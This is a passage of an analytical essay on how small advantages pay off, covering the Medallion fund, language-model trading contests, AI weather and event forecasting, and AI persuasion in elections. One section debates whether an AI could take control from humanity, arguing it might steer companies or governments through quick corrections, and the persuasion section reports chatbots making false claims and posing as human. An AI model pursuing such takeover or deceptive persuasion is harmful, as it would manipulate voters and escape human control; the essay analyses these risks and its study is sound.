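At 66% a year, $15,000 grows to $100 billion in 31 years, and $1 million grows to $6.7 trillion. According to the publisher's description of Zuckerman's book, the whole firm has made more than $100 billion in profits. So Renaissance, which managed far more than $15,000 from the start, cannot have reinvested its profits at anything like that rate. Its return stayed high for three decades, but the firm limited how much money it invested. Zuckerman lists "a willingness to cap the fund" among the reasons for its success.

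A fund has to stay small because large orders move prices. An investor can buy a few hundred shares at the current price, but buying a million means offering more to find enough sellers, and selling them means accepting less. An edge of 1.5 cents on the dollar can cover only small costs of this kind.

Suppose a bet has an edge of 1.5 cents per dollar before costs, and trading costs a tenth of a cent per dollar for every $1 million in the bet. After costs, a $1 million bet earns 1.4 cents per dollar on average, and a $15 million bet earns nothing on average.

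| Size of each bet | Edge left after costs, per dollar | Average gain per bet | Chance of a profit after 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.4 cents | $14,000 | 92% |
| $7.5 million | 0.75 cents | $56,250 | 77% |
| $12 million | 0.3 cents | $36,000 | 62% |
| $15 million | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, and real costs need not rise in a straight line, but in any market where costs rise with bet size, there is a most profitable size, and betting more than that reduces profit. A smaller bet gives a better chance of winning. A manager who wants never to have a losing year should therefore bet less than one who wants to make as much money as possible, so Medallion's unbroken record partly reflects a choice between those two goals.

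Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors, which have done much worse. In 2016, a slow year for Medallion, it gained 25% after fees, while the two outside funds gained 21.5% and 10.7%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Institutional Investor later reported that Cornell called the outside funds' returns "relatively mundane and in no way comparable to Medallion." We would expect this gap if the best opportunities can absorb only so much money, but the comparison isn't a clean test because the funds may also follow different strategies. Imitation could have limited profits too, but Fortune notes that Simons kept beating the market while competitors tried hard to copy him.

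The $100 billion is about 0.03% of the world's household wealth, if we put that wealth at a round $300 trillion for the late 2010s. Simons was worth $23 billion. The best-known record in the history of trading made him extremely rich but barely changed how the world's wealth was distributed.

Part of the reason is that a trader can win only what others are prepared to lose at current prices. When a fund buys something underpriced, it pushes the price up and shrinks the error it is profiting from. Small edges can pay enormously when they apply to something very large, as economists have argued about the pay of chief executives, but Medallion's edge applied only to pricing errors, which its own trading used up. A much better trader could presumably find errors that Renaissance missed, but it would still need counterparties, and they would have good reason to stop trading with it once they knew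 they always lost.

### Language models as traders

Since 2025, several groups have given language models money to trade. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its 17-day first season, which began on 18 October 2025, six models started with $10,000 each and traded without human help, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. They could trade six cryptocurrencies and made a decision every three minutes. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the results.

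| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −$6,267 |

Together, the six models lost 28% of their money. Each made a profit on only 25 to 30% of its trades. Qwen still came out ahead, so its average winning trade must have gained more than twice as much as its average losing trade lost. It could profit while being right about half as often as Mercer claimed to be because trades, unlike chess games, vary in how much is won or lost.

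The ranking is weak evidence of skill. Ten days into the contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) reports a simulation of traders who bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar borrowing and numbers of trades. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by that point. A contest between six such traders, playing independently, would therefore have a 47% chance of producing a winner that did that well. Soon after the tenth day, the market turned and most of the models' gains disappeared.

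Nof1's next contest used US technology stocks, and eight models each traded in four versions of it over two weeks, starting each version with $10,000. A Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026) says the models lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in only six of the 32 results. Four of those six were from Grok 4.20, which finished up 12% on average, according to ForkLog's *AI model Grok 4.2 wins Alpha Arena trading tournament*. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 results, the chance that at least one model would profit in all four versions would be about one in 300.

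That looks much more like skill, but the calculation treats the four versions as independent, even though they all ran over the same two weeks in the same kind of stocks. A model with one strong habit, such as trading little while others lost money on fees, could do well in all four for the same reason. Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under one set of instructions. A trader with Mercer's edge who placed 158 even-money bets would finish ahead only 57% of the time. Telling that trader apart from a coin-flipper would take about 27,000 bets, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the edge.

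*Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a forecasting contest for AI systems that faces the same difficulty. The contest needs between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to detect a small advantage over market prices, according to the paper's calculations.

The largest attempt to separate skill from luck uses past prices instead of live ones. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through a rising market, a falling market and a crash. Models in such tests may remember what happened, so Wang released each headline only after it was published, ran each period both with names visible and with names hidden, and checked every run for knowledge of the future. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. None of the models earned a statistically significant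 return beyond what their exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain, and their choices did no better than random stocks from the same industry.

Several groups have found that models with high scores on general tests don't trade especially well. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports this for US stocks and for bets on the prediction market Polymarket. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* found a similar mismatch in currency trading, where Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek, second in the cryptocurrency contest, lost 15.1%. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), which ran a stock-trading contest with simulated money, concludes that models can explain financial ideas without being able to trade on them. That may be right, but luck could also explain the mismatch. If luck mostly decides the ranking, it won't match any measure of ability,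 including the ability to trade.

Nof1 said that in early runs its models traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out. Even Qwen paid $1,654 in fees in the first season, about three quarters as much as its net profit. The blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, followed 11 such contests and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model did so in only two.

These results don't show that AI can't beat the market. Alpha Arena's contestants date from late 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. The contestants also get less data and slower execution than they would at a hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no trading bot he follows has a lasting edge yet, but that when such strategies start to work, people "will not hear about it for a while." Public contests would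 then mostly feature models without a strategy worth keeping secret.

Language models have done better at a narrower task. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks them to predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, and ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. This figure isn't comparable to the 50.75% that Mercer said was enough to make billions, because he was talking about bets at market prices, which already reflect what other traders expect. If everyone expects a company's earnings to rise, predicting the rise is easy, but buying the shares may earn nothing.

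## Forecasting: better on nearly every comparison, by a small margin

A weather forecast is judged by how close it comes to the actual weather, while a trader has to beat a market price, so forecasting shows more clearly than trading how often a better predictor wins and by how much. Machine-learning models are now more accurate than the best conventional weather forecasts on nearly every measure, but their errors are often only 5% to 15% smaller.

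### Weather models

Supercomputers produce conventional weather forecasts by approximately solving the equations of atmospheric physics, starting from an estimate of the present weather. Small errors in that estimate grow quickly, so weather centres run the model many times from slightly different starting points. This set of forecasts, called an ensemble, shows how uncertain the forecast is. The usual benchmark is ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

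GenCast, a model from Google DeepMind, learned from 40 years of past weather instead. It starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process from that state until it reaches day 15. Different noise produces a different forecast, so fifty runs make an ensemble. Each run takes about eight minutes on one specialised chip.

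Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, compared the two ensembles on the weather of 2019. They used 1,320 targets, each a combination of a variable, an altitude and a lead time, such as the temperature at a certain height five days ahead. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, for which lower is better:

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ · average of |x − x′|.

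Here y is the outcome, and x and x′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. Suppose an ensemble has two forecasts, 18 and 22 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 20. Each forecast misses by 2. Two random draws are also 2 degrees apart on average, since half the time they are the same forecast and half the time they differ by 4. Half of that average is subtracted, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A lone forecast of 18 degrees would score 2, which is worse. An ensemble therefore scores better when it covers the range of what might happen, but one that spreads too widely loses more on the first term than it gains on the second.

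GenCast scored significantly better than ENS on 97.4% of the targets, and on 99.8% of those more than 36 hours ahead. Its largest improvements, of 10% to 30%, were mostly in the first three to five days. The margin tended to shrink farther ahead, but GenCast still scored better. When Price and colleagues scored only the average of each ensemble, GenCast was significantly better on 82% of the targets.

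The 97.4% is the share of targets on which GenCast had the better average over a year of forecasts, not the share of days on which it was closer. Averaging makes a slightly better model more likely to win, much as a long match does for a slightly better player in the gambler's ruin. Suppose GenCast's average lead on some target is a tenth of the lead's day-to-day standard deviation. If the lead is normally distributed, GenCast is closer on only 54% of days, but over 365 independent days it has a 97% chance of the better average. These numbers are invented and real days are not independent, but a model could win on almost every target while a user who compared the two forecasts daily hardly noticed a difference.

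*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) presents a newer model, FGN, that scored better than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average and 18% at most. FGN won a larger share of its comparisons with GenCast than GenCast had won against ENS, but its largest improvement was smaller than GenCast's largest improvement over ENS.

ECMWF put a single-forecast version of its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily operation in February 2025. A 51-member ensemble version followed on 1 July, when ECMWF (2025) announced gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. ECMWF later reported in its newsletter that both versions beat their physics-based counterparts on most variables, typically with errors 5% to 15% smaller in the medium range. For rain and snow the improvement was about 10%, which ECMWF equates to getting an equally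 accurate forecast half a day to a day earlier.

The AI system doesn't lead everywhere. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* notes that it predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better but tends to underestimate their strength. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared both ensembles with weather station readings and found the raw AI forecasts 4.6% worse than the physics-based ones at one day ahead and 3.7% worse at ten days. The AI ensemble has a lower resolution, which may hurt it more at individual stations than on a global grid. Its members can also be too similar. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes the ensemble's method, found that they differed from each other notably less in the tropics than the physics-based members did. After statistical correction, though, the AI forecasts in the station study were better in the tropics at every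 lead time.

None of these comparisons transfers anything from the loser to the winner. When GenCast beat ENS, ECMWF lost nothing to Google and was free to adopt the same kind of technology. The AI models also still depend on the system they beat. GenCast was trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and the AI ensemble starts each forecast from the initial conditions that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble.

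Published forecasts help rivals too. If the two wheat farmers read the same storm warning, both can harvest in time, and each saves part of her crop without gaining on the other. A company that kept a better forecast to itself could profit at others' expense, for example by trading electricity, but only until public forecasts became as good.

The benefit to users can be much larger than the drop in error suggests. Price and colleagues consider an official deciding whether to prepare for extreme heat. Preparing costs 5% of the losses an unprepared population would suffer, so the official should prepare whenever the chance of such heat exceeds 5%. Meteorologists score forecasts for this kind of decision on a scale from 0, the value of knowing only the usual climate, to 1, the value of perfect foresight. For heat expected about once in seven years, GenCast's score one day ahead was 1.9 times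 that of ENS. But winning more comparisons does not always add this kind of value. FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets but only matched it on extreme temperatures.

### Right in nine disagreements out of ten

A simple calculation shows why a count of wins reveals so little about the size of an improvement. Two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. The better one is right with probability a and the other with probability b. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and the odds that the better forecaster is the one who is right are

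a(1 − b) to (1 − a)b.

If the better forecaster is wrong 1% of the time and the other 10%, the odds that the better one is right when they disagree are 0.99 × 0.10 to 0.01 × 0.90, or 11 to 1. If the error rates are 0.1% and 1%, the odds are about 10.1 to 1. The last column of the table is based on the two betting $1 against each other every time they disagree.

| Error rates | Disagreements per 1,000 questions | Better forecaster right when they disagree | Gain in accuracy | Better forecaster's average profit per 1,000 questions |
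|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 108 | 91.7% | 9 points | $90 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 11 | 91.0% | 0.9 points | $9 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 1.1 | 90.9% | 0.09 points | $0.90 |

Disagreements become ten times rarer at each step, and so do the chances to gain from them, even though each improvement looks as impressive as the last when judged by the disagreements alone. Shared mistakes can widen the gap between the share of disagreements that the better forecaster wins and its gain in accuracy. If the weaker forecaster also makes every mistake that the better one makes, the better one is right in every disagreement, but the gain in accuracy is still 9 points at the first step and 0.9 at the second.

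Users of the forum LessWrong discussed whether a forecaster could earn equal amounts of money from each such step. The bettor in the table could do so only by staking $10 per question after the first step and $100 after the second, and only if an opponent kept accepting the bets. One participant found rapidly shrinking returns in every concrete case he tried, such as selling insurance or betting on events.

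Returns shrink more slowly when one mistake ruins a long task. If a task has a hundred stages and any error ends it, someone who is right 90% of the time at each stage almost never finishes. At 99% the chance of finishing is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%, so the second improvement raises the chance more than the first. A third, to 99.99%, adds only 8.5 points because success is then nearly certain, and further gains have to come from longer tasks.

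Others in the discussion objected that the example follows one set of questions for too long. A forecaster who improves from 99.9% to 99.99% on easy questions may also go from hopeless to useful on harder ones, where most of the money may be. That seems right as long as there are still harder questions whose answers depend on something a forecaster can find out.

### Tournaments between people and AI

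Questions about politics and economics test that supply better than questions about tomorrow's temperature. On the forecasting website Metaculus, people and programs estimate the chances of events such as an American state restricting data centres. They score more points the closer their estimates are to the outcome and the longer they stay close. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

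These ranks don't show how large the winner's lead was. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that AIs held five of the top ten places while the Cup was still running. Its author works with one of the competing startups but warns that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests and don't prove that AIs equal human forecasters. The humans who enter also aren't necessarily the best in the world.

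Metaculus runs another contest in which its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. In the individual ranking for summer 2026, professionals took the first four places. Differences this small leave the ranking largely to chance, so an AI could win one contest in the same season that four humans finished ahead of every bot in another.

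A third comparison also points to a tie. ForecastBench tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The Institute last collected the humans' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in the autumn.

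The Cup's rankings were also a poor guide to earnings. The human entrants shared a $5,000 prize. The startup FutureSearch placed fifth, and its betting account on the prediction market Kalshi had meanwhile gained about $6,000 on $100,000. A developer at Preseen, a startup that missed the top five, had turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what such a system usually earns. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

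For most users, the benefit of AI forecasters is probably their lower cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the two are equally accurate, the AI's win probability is 50%, but a company that needs a hundred forecasts saves about a million dollars by using it. Competitors can also save by buying the same service.

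Cheap forecasts help most when they cover what would happen if people acted differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought the AIs were still behind the best superforecasters.

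### Does intelligence run out of things to predict?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that better information processing brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future, because outcomes depend more on things that nobody can know. Eventually even the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as predicting the average weather for the time of year. Extra skill helps most at intermediate horizons, where rules of thumb fail but the outcome is still predictable.

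Barak and Edelman apply this to the fear that an AI could take control from humanity. Such an AI would need a strategy that spans years and involves many unpredictable people, and they think an edge in intelligence is worth least in that kind of planning. It would also face people with their own AI, including systems that write software or find security holes but have no long-term goals. They imagine a firm run by an AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human ones, and the AI executive to have a much smaller advantage over the human one, if any.

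In support, they cite Swedish data showing that the heads of large companies score lower on army tests than doctors, on average, yet earn three times as much. But people's scores lie within a narrow range, and companies can only hire from that range, so the data are weak evidence about a machine far outside it.

Noise of this kind lowers both the better forecaster's win rate in disagreements and the gain in accuracy. Suppose the two forecasters with error rates of 1% and 10% judge the situation as before, but an unforeseeable event reverses the outcome 30% of the time. The better forecaster is now right in 67% of disagreements instead of 92%, and the gain in accuracy falls from 9 points to 3.6. If events reverse half of all outcomes, the better forecaster wins half of the disagreements and gains nothing. A small gain in accuracy can therefore come with a high win rate when both forecasters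 are nearly perfect, but not when both are close to guessing.

The weather results partly support Barak and Edelman. GenCast's biggest improvements were mostly in the first few days, and forecasts become random about 15 days ahead. But more skill can also make forecasts useful further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Nobody has tested whether AI can extend that range, since competent AI forecasters are too new to have a multi-year record.

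A more serious difficulty is that an agent may be able to control what it cannot predict. Someone balancing a broom upright on one hand cannot predict which way it will lean in a minute, but they can watch it and move their hand whenever it starts to fall. Suppose the broom's tilt starts at one millimetre and doubles every tenth of a second. Without correction, it passes a metre after one second. If the person brings it back to within a millimetre every tenth of a second, it never exceeds two millimetres, and they need to predict only a tenth of a second ahead to do this.

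An AI that wanted a company to succeed, or a government to fail, could work in the same way, without a ten-year plan. It would need to notice deviations quickly and have enough influence to correct them. Forecasters can't correct the weather, but executives have some influence over their companies. Barak and Edelman could answer that reacting quickly is a short-term skill, which people with short-term AI would also have. When several parties want different outcomes, the result depends on who has more influence and acts sooner. So the AI wouldn't need long-range prediction, but this doesn't establish that it would win.

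Another objection, from a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay, is that it isn't enough to show that most elaborate strategies fail, because an AI needs to find only one that people can't match. That is true, but the AI would also have to recognise that strategy before trying it, and the essay's argument about noise applies to that judgement too.

### A ball that is already round

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, thinks intelligence has an optimum. In posts from March 2026 that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares making a system more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is so round that further work hardly matters. He accepts that individual humans are below the bound and that machines have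 faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

A biased coin illustrates such a bound. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, nobody can predict more than 60% of its tosses correctly, on average. Someone who doesn't know the bias can estimate it from past tosses, but after a hundred tosses the estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points. A cleverer observer with the same hundred tosses and no other information can do little better.

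The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, apply the idea to politics. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because those people are already close to the limit. The 2026 tournaments don't yet show whether they're right. The bots closed a 20-point deficit in about a year, which could mean either that both sides have reached a limit or that the bots are about to pass the humans. A clear and growing lead over professionals on political questions would count against the prediction.

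Even if Chollet is right about the bound, it only limits how much a system can extract from each piece of information. The system could still process more information, just as a country can double its electricity supply by building twice as many power stations, even though physics limits their efficiency. Smith argues similarly that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas a data centre can run more copies of an AI as long as someone pays for the hardware. An actor with far more copies than its rivals could then produce far more without being smarter. But if everyone can buy the hardware, total output can grow greatly while relative shares stay the same.

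Smith also doubts that groups of people with ordinary tools can match everything a machine can do. He conjectures that some parts of nature and society follow "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for any person to grasp or explain but regular enough for a machine to exploit. Language is the one good example so far. Researchers failed for decades to find simple rules behind human conversation, and language models then learned to converse without them. If turbulence or economies behave in the same way, an AI could control them without anyone understanding how, and human intelligence would be further from optimal than Chollet believes.

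## Persuasion and elections: small shifts in opinion and winner-take-all results

A small edge in votes can win an election, because the candidate with one more vote takes office, whereas a small edge in forecasting brings a small gain in accuracy. Recent experiments show that AI systems persuade people better than human experts do, at least in writing. A single conversation typically moves opinions by about 10 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that shift fades within months. Its value in an election depends mainly on how close the race is and how many voters the AI can reach.

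### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 written conversations with a partner who might be a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

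The AI was more persuasive than every group. It moved opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. The researchers also made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, counting some debaters again after coaching, and none exceeded the AI's average.

As with the weather models, the AI's win probability is close to one when we compare average shifts in opinion over many conversations, but much lower when we compare a single pair of conversations. Suppose one person talks to the AI and another to a debater, and shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points across people (an invented figure). The AI then produces the larger shift in only about 58% of pairs.

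The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Debaters who were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at key moments still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made only about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. This advantage may be smaller in speech, which limits how fast anyone can make claims.

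The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, a difference of 14.7 pence. Its 1,528 conversations brought in about £325 more than the same number of control conversations would have. Since nobody could give more than £1, the experiment can't show how much the AI or the canvassers could raise from donors who were free to give more.

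### How far opinions move, and for how long

In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by 13.9 points compared with the control group. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the three policy experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect went from less than twice the humans' to nearly five times as large, while its lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

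A larger study from the year before, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. It had 76,977 British participants across three experiments, though this total may count some people more than once. The average effect was 9.4 points, and the estimated effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

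Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but a larger share of those claims tended to be false. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate, but nearly 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive combination. Telling a model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion.

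In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the American presidential election of 2024 or in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. *Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots* (2025) gives 1,530 for Canada and 2,118 for Poland. Chatbots supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Chatbots supporting Trump moved Harris's supporters towards him by 1.5 points in one press account and 2.3 in the other. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points.

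Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that the chatbots were roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent US presidential elections. If that comparison refers to the 3.9-point shift, an advertisement moves support by about one point.

People can warm to a candidate without changing their vote, as when a Trump supporter's rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 but they still vote for Trump. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author on the study, as saying that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they would vote, and about one in 25 in the United States. He added that intentions aren't the same as votes, and that about a third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month.

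### One voter in a hundred

Suppose the final margin in an election is normally distributed around the expected margin m, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The candidate's chance of winning is then

Φ(m/3),

where Φ is the same function as in the calculation of a trading fund's chance of a profit. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from the rival and gives one to the candidate, so converting 1% of voters moves the margin by 2 points.

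| Expected margin | Chance of winning | Chance after converting 1% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points behind | 0.00003% | 0.0007% |
| 5 points behind | 5% | 16% |
| 1 point behind | 37% | 63% |
| Level | 50% | 75% |
| 5 points ahead | 95% | 99% |

In every row, 10,000 people change sides if a million vote. In a tied race, this raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, but a candidate who is 15 points behind would have to convert 7.5% of voters to tie.

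The benefit also depends on how predictable the result is. If the standard deviation were 6 points instead of 3, converting 1% of voters in a tied race would raise the chance of winning to only 63%.

### Getting voters to talk

Unlike researchers, who pay people to hold a conversation, campaigns have to find people who want one. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts through an AI system, and about 400 recipients (1.7%) had a conversation with it, according to CBS News. The consulting firm Vector Political got 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts (1.2%).

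Suppose a campaign in a tied race texts every voter, 1.7% of them talk to the chatbot, and one in 25 of those who do switch sides, as in the American experiment. The campaign converts 0.07% of voters and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51.8%. If only a third of the switches last until election day, its chance is 50.6%. To convert 1% of voters at the American rate, the campaign would need a quarter of the electorate to talk to the chatbot, even if every switch lasted until election day.

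In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what it costs to get people's attention. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it typed at least two messages. Combining such trials with survey experiments, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by conventional advertising. Both estimates are probably too low, because the study counted anyone who came to support a policy as a vote.

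The comparison also favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots work as well in real life as in a survey, which they acknowledge may overstate the chatbot's effect. For advertisements, they assumed that the real-life effect is only 1% of the survey effect, the lowest of twelve experts' estimates. The experts' median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter.

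On the other hand, Chen and colleagues' chatbot was probably much less persuasive than it could have been. In the surveys it did no better than advertisements, whereas Lin's chatbots did four times as well. Its instructions were based on door-to-door canvassing, emphasizing listening and rapport, and in the second survey it typically wrote 281 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the AI in the 2026 experiments wrote in an average message. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to canvass in this empathetic style made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Vector trains its agents in the same style, so today's campaigns may also be getting less out of each conversation than they could.

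Some voters seek out a chatbot's advice themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, or about a fifth of all adults. If a fifth of voters consulted a chatbot about an election and it persuaded one in 25 of them to switch to the same candidate, 0.8% of all voters would switch. In an otherwise even race, that would raise the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

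This example is close to a worst case. Many people who look up information with a chatbot never ask about politics, and those who do use products from several companies. ChatGPT told the man in West Virginia that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, and OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias. A researcher interviewed by NPR expected chatbots to reinforce users' existing leanings, which would change few votes. But in the example, greater attention lets a chatbot with the same persuasive skill raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points instead of 2.

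It also gives the power to the company that runs the chatbot rather than to a campaign, and the company could influence many races at once. A party that is tied in 40 seats can expect to win 20 of them. If its chance in each rises to 70%, it can expect to win 28, and those eight extra seats can decide who controls a legislature.

### When both sides have chatbots

If both candidates convert 1% of voters, 2% of voters change their minds but the margin stays the same. A better model therefore helps a campaign only to the extent that it outperforms the rival's. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points to its persuasive effect. Suppose one campaign's chatbot shifts opinions by 9.4 points and converts 1% of voters. If the other campaign uses a model trained with ten times the computing power, reaches just as many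 people and converts voters in proportion to the model's larger effect, it converts 1.17% and wins an otherwise tied race about 54% of the time.

Rivals might also catch up without buying more computing power. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, was paired with a second model that chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9 and made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

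Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides can use the best models, the companies that build them could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

Opponents can also respond. In each experimental conversation, participants heard from only one persuader and could hardly tell which claims were false. But the most persuasive chatbots make many mistakes, which a rival campaign or a journalist can find and publicise. Labelling chatbots as AI probably helps less, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

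### What the winner gets

A candidate who wins by one vote gets the same office as one who wins by a million. The stake is large but limited. If the term is four years, a 25-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning adds one year in office on average. An American president needs Congress to pass laws and budgets, can have orders blocked by courts, and can't be elected more than twice. The office's authority gives the president power only as long as officials and soldiers carry out the president's orders.

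These limits can fail if the winner can change the rules. In Hungary in 2010, the party Fidesz and its ally won about 53% of the party-list vote and just over two thirds of the seats. That let them replace the constitution the following year without the opposition's votes. A winner with that much power can use one victory to make the next more likely. If a party that won once had a 95% chance of winning each later election, it would stay in power for 20 terms on average. With four-year terms, the same 25-point rise in its chance of winning the first election would then add an average of 20 years in power instead of one.

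In Germany's election of March 1933, the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, after weeks of violence against their opponents. They needed a two-thirds majority in parliament to let Hitler's government make laws without it. They got that majority by keeping out the Communist deputies, intimidating others with stormtroopers and making promises to the Centre Party, rather than by persuading more voters.

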